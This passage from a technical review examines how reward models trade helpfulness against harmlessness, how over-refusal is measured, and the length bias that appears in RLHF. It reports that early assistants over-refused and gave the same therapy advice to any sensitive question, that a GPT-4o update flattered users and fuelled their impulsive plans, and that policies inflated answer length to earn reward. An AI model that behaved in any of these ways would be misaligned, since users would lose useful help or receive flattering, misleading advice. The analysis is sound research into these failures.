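Even with these labels, Zhou and colleagues found that the top reward models for helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. Among the top ten, the rank correlation was −0.57, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Starling-RM-34B was the best dedicated reward model for harmlessness but only moderate for helpfulness, while Eurus-RM-7B was the best for helpfulness and average for harmlessness.

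This is fairly weak evidence of a trade-off. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Picking the top ten also pushes the correlation down, because a model that is mediocre at one goal only gets into the group if it is good at the other. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, those that judged helpfulness better usually judged harmlessness better too, with a rank correlation of about +0.67 between their average published scores for the two goals.

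Some of the general-purpose language models on the leaderboard also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies. That lowers a model's harmlessness score even when there is no conflict in what it has learned about good answers. The finer labels were only in the test. The reward models had learned from other data, and the labels in that data could still cause a trade-off.

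### One network, two goals

Isolating interference inside a network requires reward models that differ only in the goals they learned. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained such models from three sizes of SmolLM2 and three of GPT-2, both families of small language models. They trained each size on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part or both, with three random seeds each. They tested the resulting 54 reward models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from existing benchmarks.

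The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. On the harmlessness tasks, the mixed models averaged about 61% accuracy, compared with about 71% for the harmless-only models. On the helpfulness tasks, the averages were about 50% for the mixed models and 51% for the helpful-only models. Mixing therefore reduced accuracy mainly on harmlessness, which fits the composition of the data, since about 73% of HH-RLHF concerns helpfulness. On one set of dangerous requests, the harmless-only models scored the refusal higher 96% of the time, while the mixed models did so only 42% of the time.

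Tanwar and Atanasova also measured how much of what the specialists got right survives in the mixed model. They call this behavioural retention:

retention = (test items that the mixed model and at least one specialist get right) / (test items that at least one specialist gets right)

If at least one specialist is right on 80 items and the mixed model is right on 48 of those, retention is 0.6. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was high for ordinary instruction-following (0.96 on one such task) and for refusing offensive requests (0.87), but about 0.24 on some tasks with deliberately misleading answers.

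These averages look worse than they are. The two specialists often make opposite choices, so between them they get almost everything right. A single model could match that only if it could tell the cases apart. Tanwar and Atanasova's results on XSTest illustrate this. The last column is the plain average of the other two.

| Reward model | Prefers the refusal on unsafe prompts | Prefers the answer on safe prompts | Average |
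|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 12% | 91% | 51% |
| Harmless-only | 99% | 6% | 52% |
| Mixed | 86% | 64% | 75% |

The helpful-only model nearly always prefers an answer and the harmless-only model nearly always prefers a refusal, so neither does much better than chance overall. Only the mixed model has learned to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. It scores lower than one of the specialized models in each column, but it would be the best of the three for training an assistant.

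Even when the mixed model chose correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the specialists. Smaller gaps between the scores for good and bad answers push the model being trained less strongly towards the good ones, unless the developer or the algorithm rescales the reward.

### When harmlessness training won on helpfulness

Some of the helpfulness tasks in these experiments include an answer that looks good but does not do what the user asked, such as a fluent reply to a slightly different question. Surprisingly, the harmless-only models beat the helpful-only models on these tasks, 74% to 23% on one and 65% to 21% on another. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust against deceptive answers.

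The harmless-only models may have learned to prefer answers that look less helpful. On an easy instruction-following task with no tricks, they chose the better answer only 18% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same preference would also lead them to reject attractive wrong answers on misleading tasks. They could have learned it from the labels, given how many of the preferred replies in Chehbouni and colleagues' audit were failures. A robust judge should do well on both kinds of task, but the helpful-only and harmless-only models each do well on only one.

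### Neurons that serve both goals

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the conflict inside the networks. A neuron is a unit that outputs a number, its activation, for each input. For each kind of data, they selected roughly the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation and tested their influence by setting their activations to zero (ablation).

Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmless-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and raised it slightly on helpfulness tasks. The same procedure in the helpful-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. In the mixed models, ablating the most active neurons lowered accuracy by 6 points on helpfulness tasks and 13 on harmlessness tasks. Ablating randomly chosen neurons had less effect, so the method does find neurons that matter for these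 tasks.

Tanwar and Atanasova take the gains on the opposite goal as a sign that these neurons suppress it, but the gains don't establish this. A simpler explanation is that damaging a scorer moves its choices towards guessing, which lowers accuracy where it was above chance and raises it where it was below. In the harmless-only models, accuracy on unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 99% to 71%, while accuracy on safe ones rose from 6% to 33%. Both moved towards 50%, as did accuracy on most of the other two-answer tasks.

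The neurons on both lists provide more direct evidence. About half of the neurons on either list were on both, compared with 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. Ablating only the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by about a point or less.

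Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the two goals use their shared neurons in incompatible ways, or whether those neurons just hold information that both goals need, such as what the user is asking. They copied activations from each specialist into the shared neurons of the mixed model, a technique called patching. They scored a task +1 if both specialists' activations moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had any effect. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, which suggests that the two goals do use the same neurons in incompatible ways. But the average on helpfulness tasks was −0.04, so patching gives hardly any evidence of a conflict there.

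### Does the interference disappear in larger models?

Model size seems to matter in these experiments, where the largest model has 1.7 billion parameters. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the mixed SmolLM2 models scored below the average of the two specialists by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. The gap would be expected to shrink this way if interference comes from a lack of capacity in the network. GPT-2, which dates from 2019, does not follow this pattern, with gaps of about 5, 4 and 6 points from the smallest model to the largest. GPT-2 Large was also unusual because its mixed version varied widely between training runs and was barely affected by ablation.

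All 54 reward models also learned from the same data set. Its labels favor competent answers in one half of the data and failed answers in the other, so a network trained on both halves is trained in opposite directions on competence. Some of the conflict in the shared neurons may therefore come from the labels.

Other experiments suggest that interference also affects larger models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a policy with about 7 billion parameters, to be safer. Its score for rejecting harmful requests rose from 45 to 90, but its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 64.3 to 57.3. The researchers then removed the part of each safety update that lay along directions important for general abilities. With one version of this method, the model scored 89 on rejecting harmful requests and 63.4 on following instructions, recovering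 nearly nine-tenths of the lost instruction-following score with little loss of safety. The goals did not require that drop in instruction following, because a model can follow harmless formatting instructions and still refuse dangerous requests.

Training on a single subject can also make a reward model worse. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that narrow preference training brought a state-of-the-art reward model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, whatever the content of the data. Training on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful answers in one domain reversed the model's preferences in seven other domains. The experiment did not train helpfulness and harmlessness together, so it doesn't measure the conflict between them, but it makes it less likely that unwanted effects of one kind of training on another occur only in small networks.

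### Do the goals conflict by nature?

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues for a strong form of intrinsic conflict, in which parameter changes that make a highly capable model more capable generally make it less safe. It reasons that a model becomes capable by learning broad patterns, whereas safety requires it to respect sharp and arbitrary exceptions, which it smooths over as it learns the patterns better.

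The paper supports this with only a sketch of a proof, and the argument depends heavily on the premise that safety consists of arbitrary exceptions. But recognising that a user wants to hurt someone also requires learning broad patterns, and a more capable model may be better at it. Capability also differs from helpfulness, since a very capable model can still refuse a harmless request.

Huang and colleagues argue that helpfulness and harmlessness can reinforce each other. They describe harmlessness as "not a constraint on helpfulness but a necessary component of it." For example, laboratory advice that leaves out a safety step is both dangerous and unhelpful. When the two goals conflict, they propose ranking them according to the setting. Harmlessness would come first in an educational tool for children, and helpfulness would come first in a creative writing tool. An expert might also get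 more leeway than a member of the public.

Goals need a priority order only if they sometimes conflict, so using one partly supports the view that the conflict is in the goals themselves. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the goals requires trade-offs and that there is no precise way to measure how they interact.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues described a possible trade-off as a limitation of their data set. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at 100 prominent papers that cite this work and found that about half mention the trade-off, or a similar "alignment tax", as a drawback of making models safer. They think the apparent contradiction arises mainly because developers consider ethics only at the end, after training a model on internet text for a different purpose.

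Much of the dispute is about how many requests are like the one for murder instructions. A person can believe that such a request has no answer that is both helpful and safe, and also that refusing to discuss alphabet soup is simply a mistake. The disagreement is then about how far today's models are from the Pareto front.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

To estimate how much of the conflict lies in the goals, researchers could take prompts on which helpfulness and safety scores disagree and ask skilled writers for better replies. One group of raters would then judge the replies for usefulness and another for safety. The training method Safe RLHF also collects these judgements separately. If both groups rank the same new reply first, the earlier disagreement came from the replies on offer. OpenAI's safe-completions approach relies on such replies being available. The prompts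 for which nobody can write one would give an estimate of the conflict in the goals.

To test the labels, researchers could repeat Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment with the same prompts and base models but better preferred replies. If the mixed models matched the specialists, bad labels would have caused most of the gap. If a gap remained, the researchers could keep the new labels and use larger networks, or a separate network for each goal. If that closed the gap, it would suggest interference.

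Each of these experiments needs helpfulness and safety scores for the same model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety must reduce usefulness. Researchers would also have to report results for safe and unsafe prompts separately. If the conflict lies mostly in the goals, better labels and larger networks should leave most of it in place, concentrated in requests such as the one about system vulnerabilities. If it lies mostly in the labels or the network, these changes should make the model refuse fewer safe prompts without making it more willing to help with dangerous ones.

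## How has training for safety cost helpfulness, and training for approval cost safety?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described a case where training for one goal damaged another. Anthropic's early assistants became so cautious that they were of little use on sensitive subjects. Three years later, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT so eager to please that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. Both companies were explaining their own mistakes, and neither reported a controlled test of the cause.

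### The same advice for every sensitive question

Early in the project that produced the HH-RLHF data, Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. A policy would recommend therapy and professional help to users who expressed any displeasure, which doesn't help someone who is annoyed about a late train. This habit greatly limited the models' usefulness, and traces of it remained in the later models.

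Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. On a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, a policy can probably score very well by replying "I can't answer that," so it only has to learn to recognise harmful requests. Helpfulness is harder to learn because it requires good answers on many different subjects.

Separate score curves for helpfulness prompts and provoking prompts supported this diagnosis. Bai and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter policy and regularly sampled its replies to prompts of both kinds that they had kept out of training. They scored these replies with the preference model that supplied the reward, then compared the scores with those of the replies in their human comparison data.

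On provoking prompts, the policy's average score was about as high as the scores of the best replies in the comparison data. On helpfulness prompts, its average was within the ordinary range, so it had plenty of room to improve. A single average over all prompts would have hidden this difference.

The curves show only how the preference model scored the replies, so they don't prove over-optimisation by themselves. Bai and colleagues knew from the replies that the behaviour was bad. They also found that their preference models became less reliable at high scores, probably because the data contained few replies that scored so well. A further rise in the harmlessness score was therefore weak evidence of better behaviour.

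The KL penalty did little to restrain the policy. Its strength was 0.001 and the KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. If one reply scores 0.1 points higher than another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is only 52.5%.

### Data that taught only what to avoid

More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. If a flat refusal counts as the least harmful reply, a policy that already refuses has almost nothing left to learn from it. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it.

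The way they collected data made this very hard to learn. Crowdworkers marked the more harmful reply at each turn, so conversations tended to get worse as they went on. The comparisons showed the preference model which replies to avoid, but beyond the first turn they didn't show it what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request would look like.

Asking crowdworkers to choose the less harmful reply had problems too. In early versions of the experiment, some found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while also selecting against it, and made mistakes. Bai and colleagues planned to ask workers to choose the best possible reply in future, with clearer instructions. OpenAI's safe-completions approach has a similar aim, since it rewards replies that are both useful and safe.

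In the meantime, they partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This changed how often the policy was trained on each kind of prompt but left the preference model unchanged.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a policy can't yet tell harmful questions from harmless ones that sound sensitive, so it treats them all alike. A stock reply about seeking help scores 2 points higher than a proper answer on a harmful question and 1 point lower on a harmless one.

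If 40% of the sensitive-sounding questions are harmful, the stock reply gains 0.2 points on average, and training makes it more common. If the developer adds harmless questions until only 25% are harmful, the stock reply loses 0.25 points on average, and training makes it rarer. The gain becomes a loss when the harmful share falls below a third. The share of each kind of question therefore acts much like a weight.

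In this example, the new mixture removes the over-caution by making the policy answer harmful questions as well as harmless ones. A policy that could tell them apart would score higher than both the over-cautious policy and the new one. It would need harmless prompts that sound sensitive to learn the difference, and these would help more than extra prompts about cooking.

The conflict inside the reward model was probably not the main cause of the exaggerated replies. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training their largest preference model, its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only 1.5%, compared with 7.4% for their smallest. Safety also did not require extreme caution. Bai and colleagues described their later models, trained for both goals, as very helpful and much less harmful than models trained only to help.

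### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw this as a possible safety problem because it could affect users' mental health, make them emotionally dependent on the model or encourage risky behaviour. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

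OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal can also reward agreement.

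The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish the weights or a comparison with the thumbs signal removed, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

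Before launch, offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked fine. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. These A/B tests measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who asks for advice in good faith. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results with users and later said this was the wrong decision.

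By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI rolled back the whole update, the return to more balanced answers does not show which change caused the problem.

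### Why a new reward term weakens the old ones

Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, so training on this signal alone favors the frank answer. The developer then adds a signal from thumbs ratings that gives the frank answer 0.3 points and the flattering one 0.9. If the new signal has a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.95 for the frank answer and 1.05 for the flattering one, so training now favors the flattering answer.

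The primary signal still scores the frank answer 0.2 points higher, and its weight hasn't changed. But the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher, so the flattering answer wins overall if the thumbs signal has more than a third of the primary signal's weight.

Several changes can also together cause a problem that none of them causes alone. Under the covariance rule, each term in the weighted sum raises or lowers a behaviour by its own amount. Suppose the primary signal contributes −0.10 for sycophancy and three new terms contribute +0.04 each. Sycophancy still falls with one new term (a total of −0.06) or two (−0.02), but rises with all three (+0.02).

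This would fit OpenAI's report that each change had looked good separately, but the numbers are invented. The changes also included new data and memory features, which are not reward terms, so their effects might not simply add together.

In GRPO, adding a reward term can weaken the existing ones even when the new term scores frank and flattering answers equally on average, because GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the primary signal has a standard deviation of 1, and the developer adds an uncorrelated term with the same weight and spread. The total then has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so a one-point lead on the primary signal adds about 0.71 to the advantage instead of 1.

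Adding a term to the reward does little harm if it favors the same answers as the existing terms. But a term that rewards users' approval is likely to work against honest advice when someone wants support for a bad decision.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers test for over-refusal by giving a model harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. A harmless prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program, and a harmful one how to kill a person. The refusal rate on the harmless prompts measures over-refusal, and the results on the harmful prompts show whether the model is still safe.

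XSTest, the benchmark that Chehbouni and colleagues used, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses it with an automated judge, WildGuard, to measure refusals and harmful responses separately, because a response can avoid refusing without providing the harmful help. But WildGuard can also label a response harmful when the response only repeats the request or begins to comply, so the rate of harmful responses may overstate how much real help a model gives with harmful requests.

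The choice of judge can also affect the results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, uses two judges from different model families and analyses where they disagree. It warns that measured refusal and compliance depend heavily on the benchmark, the evaluator, the prompts and the setting where people use the model. An over-refusal rate from one company's private test therefore isn't directly comparable with a rate from XSTest.

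### Have both improved together?

In recent reports from Anthropic, both rates improved in some tests and moved in opposite directions in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, compares several models on single requests in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy. It reports results for the API without a system prompt and for the claude.ai chat product with one.

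| Model | Harmless response rate, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model did not facilitate the harm. On the API, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of these requests and Fable 5 on 3.06%. The over-refusal rate barely changed, from 0.01% for Fable 5 to zero for Fable 5.1. On claude.ai, over-refusal fell from 0.59% to 0.34%, while the harmless response rate stayed almost the same.

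Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to give an injection dose but explained in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades conservatively, so it counted many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use. A harm-reduction worker might consider some of these answers good, so part of the measured decline depends on what Anthropic counts as a failure.

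Smaller models show a clearer improvement on some tasks. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, as a coding agent on 61 harmful security requests and 61 permitted ones, running each request ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%. These requests cover only a small part of security work.

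In June 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in similar coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless requests more often. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test on disordered eating. Its harmless response rate on the API was 95.64%, slightly below Opus 5's 96.89%.

These figures are weak evidence about the reward because they describe whole systems. Fable 5.1 has the same weights on the API and on claude.ai, but the system prompt reduces its failures from about 53 to 5 per 1,000 harmful requests and raises over-refusals from none to about 3 per 1,000 harmless ones. Successive models also differ in training data and abilities, not just in their rewards.

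Anthropic ran these tests without the automated filters that the released version of Fable 5.1 has for dangerous requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says the filters will block some harmless uses. They make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but they are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. People doing legitimate security work may therefore get more refusals than the table shows.

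Refusal rates also miss other kinds of failure. A model that recommends therapy to everyone who complains may never refuse a request, so a low over-refusal rate does not rule out the behaviour that Bai and colleagues saw. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused political requests less often than Sonnet 5 but was about as likely to dodge sensitive questions or answer them too cautiously. A test of harmful requests could also miss the GPT-4o problem, because a user who wants praise for a reckless plan may not ask for anything forbidden. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 rarely over-refused but gave longer and more detailed answers than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

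## Why do answers grow longer when a model is trained to be helpful?

Rewards for helpfulness often have no term for brevity. A reward model trained on people's choices can even favor length, because raters pick the longer of two answers slightly more often. The policy can then easily earn a higher reward by writing longer answers, since adding a sentence is simpler than finding a better answer.

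*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked why adults don't roll out of bed. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards, it wrote seven sentences that also covered the risk of injury, medical conditions and medication. The longer answer begins by attributing the behavior to muscle control and ends by saying it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

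### A small preference and a large change

Preference data can favor longer replies only very slightly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred replies in the HH-RLHF dataset average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the same study, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gave answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, far outside the data's usual range.

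A four-token gap between preferred and rejected replies can therefore lead to growth of more than four tokens, because the gap only sets the direction in which the score rises. The covariance rule predicts that training will keep making longer answers more common for as long as they tend to earn above-average reward. Raters saw few answers as long as the ones the policy ends up writing, so the data does little to correct the score at those lengths.

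The same pattern appears in separate reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations between reward and length of 0.18 to 0.39 on HH-RLHF for three reward models trained on helpful and harmless comparisons. The size of the correlation poorly predicted how much longer answers became in training. Answers grew most, by 34%, for Alpaca, which had the weakest correlation, and by only 2% for BLOOMZ, which had the strongest. The starting policies also differed, which could have affected the growth.

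The growth in length seems to come from training for helpfulness. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data alone, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Reinforcement learning against that model did not make answers longer, which makes sense because a short refusal is often harmless. The outputs eventually looked strange in other ways.

### How much of the reward gain is length?

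Singhal and colleagues tested three helpfulness data sets whose labels came from different sources. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions and uses upvotes as labels. RLCD has conversations in which a language model was told to write one good reply and one bad one. For each data set, they trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO, starting from models with 7 billion parameters.

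They then grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and compared the average reward before and after training within each range. This measures how much of the reward gain remains when answers of similar length are compared.

| Data set | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
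| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers, and only 2% came from other changes. The 2% is a shaky estimate, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A second run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and other changes still accounted for only 15% of the gain. The Stack answers were near the length limit from the start, so they had little room to gain reward by getting longer.

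### Rewarding length alone

If most of the gain comes from length, a reward that measures nothing else might work almost as well. Singhal and colleagues tried this with the formula

R = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest at a target length and falls as answers get shorter or longer than that. With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5. OpenAI models, simulating a panel of human raters, compared the trained policies with the starting model. The last column shows the results of a simpler method, which draws eight answers from the starting model and keeps the longest.

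| Data set | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length reward matched the learned reward to within two points on every data set. A developer who saw only the win rates could not tell that one policy was trained without any information about quality.

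The last column is evidence against the explanation that the simulated raters just prefer long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than the answers of the policy trained for length but won less often, so training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though the answers became longer.

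### Which countermeasures worked

Singhal and colleagues first tried changing the reinforcement learning but not the reward model. They strengthened the KL penalty, excluded long answers from the updates, added a length penalty and rescaled the rewards. In every run that worked, answers still ended up longer than those of the starting model, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO. The length penalty worked on only one of the three data sets, because on the other two the reward did not rise during training.

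Some of these changes shorten answers with little effect on how often raters prefer them. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated raters still chose the shorter answers over those from standard PPO 49% of the time, so the extra hundred or so tokens had added almost nothing that these raters valued. On RLCD, however, the same change lowered the win rate against standard PPO to 41%.

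A KL penalty controls length imprecisely because it restrains every kind of change to the model. Park and colleagues instead added a length penalty for each token to the DPO objective. Models trained with this length penalty and a weak KL penalty wrote answers about as long as models trained with a strong KL penalty alone. The models with the length penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on a summarisation data set.

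The reward model is the other place to intervene. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues balanced each data set by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at every difference in length. They measured the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

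| Data set | Correlation, original data | Correlation, balanced data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, so much of the accuracy before balancing had depended on length. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed after balancing. Balancing clearly succeeded only on Stack, where the policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens, down from 203), and the simulated raters preferred it to standard PPO 57% of the time.

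Length bias is hard to remove, possibly because reward models learn to rely on length from a small set of easy training pairs and learn very little from the harder ones. Singhal and colleagues followed the models' predictions on individual pairs. On most pairs, the scores for the two answers stayed close together, which suggests that the models learned little from them. The pairs with a large gap in scores mostly followed the rule that longer is better, including those where the reward model was confidently wrong.

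### A second head for length

Instead of removing length from the data, a developer can give the reward model a separate place to store it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do this with a reward model that has two output layers, called heads. Both read the same internal state of the network. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training works as follows:

1. The model predicts the rater's choice from the sum r_Q + r_L, using the usual preference loss.
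2. A second loss ties the length head to the number of tokens and separates the quality head from it: |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length). Its lowest value is −1, when r_L follows length perfectly and r_Q has no correlation with it.
3. A third loss pushes the weights of the two heads towards being orthogonal, so that they read different directions in the network's internal state. The weights have a fixed scale, because the quality head could otherwise satisfy both extra losses by shrinking to zero.
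4. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only r_Q as the reward.

This works because the first step adds the two heads' scores together. Suppose a rater chose the longer of two answers, and the length head scores it 1 point higher. Even if the quality head scores both answers equally, the preference loss is 0.31, compared with 0.69 without the length head. Training therefore adjusts the quality head less to fit choices that length already explains.

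In tests on a public set of human-rated conversations, the correlation between ODIN's r_Q and answer length was −0.03. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. When raters preferred the shorter answer, ODIN matched their choice 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for an ordinary reward model, but this is still worse than guessing. This may be because ODIN measures its correlation across answers to many different prompts, which can leave a preference for the longer of two answers to the *same* prompt.

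The policies improved more clearly. Chen and colleagues trained many with different settings and plotted each one's score from a GPT-4 judge against its average length. From 210 tokens upwards, the best policies trained with ODIN scored higher than the best policies of the same length trained with the ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty and reward clipping were added to the ordinary model. Eight students compared answers from policies of similar average length and preferred ODIN's in each comparison. Their guidelines asked them to consider brevity, so raters with other instructions might have found a smaller difference.

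Shen and colleagues had earlier used a similar idea with two separate networks. A small network with noise added to its input learns simple patterns such as length, a large one learns the rest, and only the large one supplies the reward. This reduced the correlations on HH-RLHF to between 0.14 and 0.30.

### A bias that is not a straight line

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that their reward model's score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A length penalty that subtracts the same amount for every token doesn't match this curve, since it would suit a score that rose equally with each extra token. ODIN's correlation also measures a straight-line relationship.

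A fixed penalty per token works badly when the effect of length on the score levels off. Suppose length adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 per token removes the bias for answers of up to 100 tokens, but a 300-token answer then scores 2 points lower than an equally good 100-token one.

Zhao and colleagues' method starts with an ordinary reward model that has the length bias. A second, small model then learns to predict an answer's reward from its length alone, which gives the curve relating length to reward. In the last stage, the reward model trains on the preference data again, with an extra loss that penalizes any correlation between its scores and the small model's predictions. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time, so the curve is updated as the bias changes.

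They tested the result on HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, and with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Reward model | Qwen: accuracy when the longer answer was preferred | Qwen: accuracy when the shorter answer was preferred | Gemma: longer preferred | Gemma: shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
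| Bias Fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and trained policies on the new labels with DPO. With Qwen, answers averaged 254 tokens with the ordinary reward model and 174 with Bias Fitting, while the win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 61.7% to 67.3%.

### Do newer reward models still favour length?

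Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard, and an older one based on DeBERTa. It used school maths problems because a correct solution can be longer without being more correct.

Each problem had three answers: a wrong one (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171) and a verbose correct one (477). A language model produced the verbose answer by rewriting the concise one with more explanation. The reward model had to score either correct answer above the wrong one. If length has no influence, its accuracy should be the same for the concise and verbose versions.

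| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

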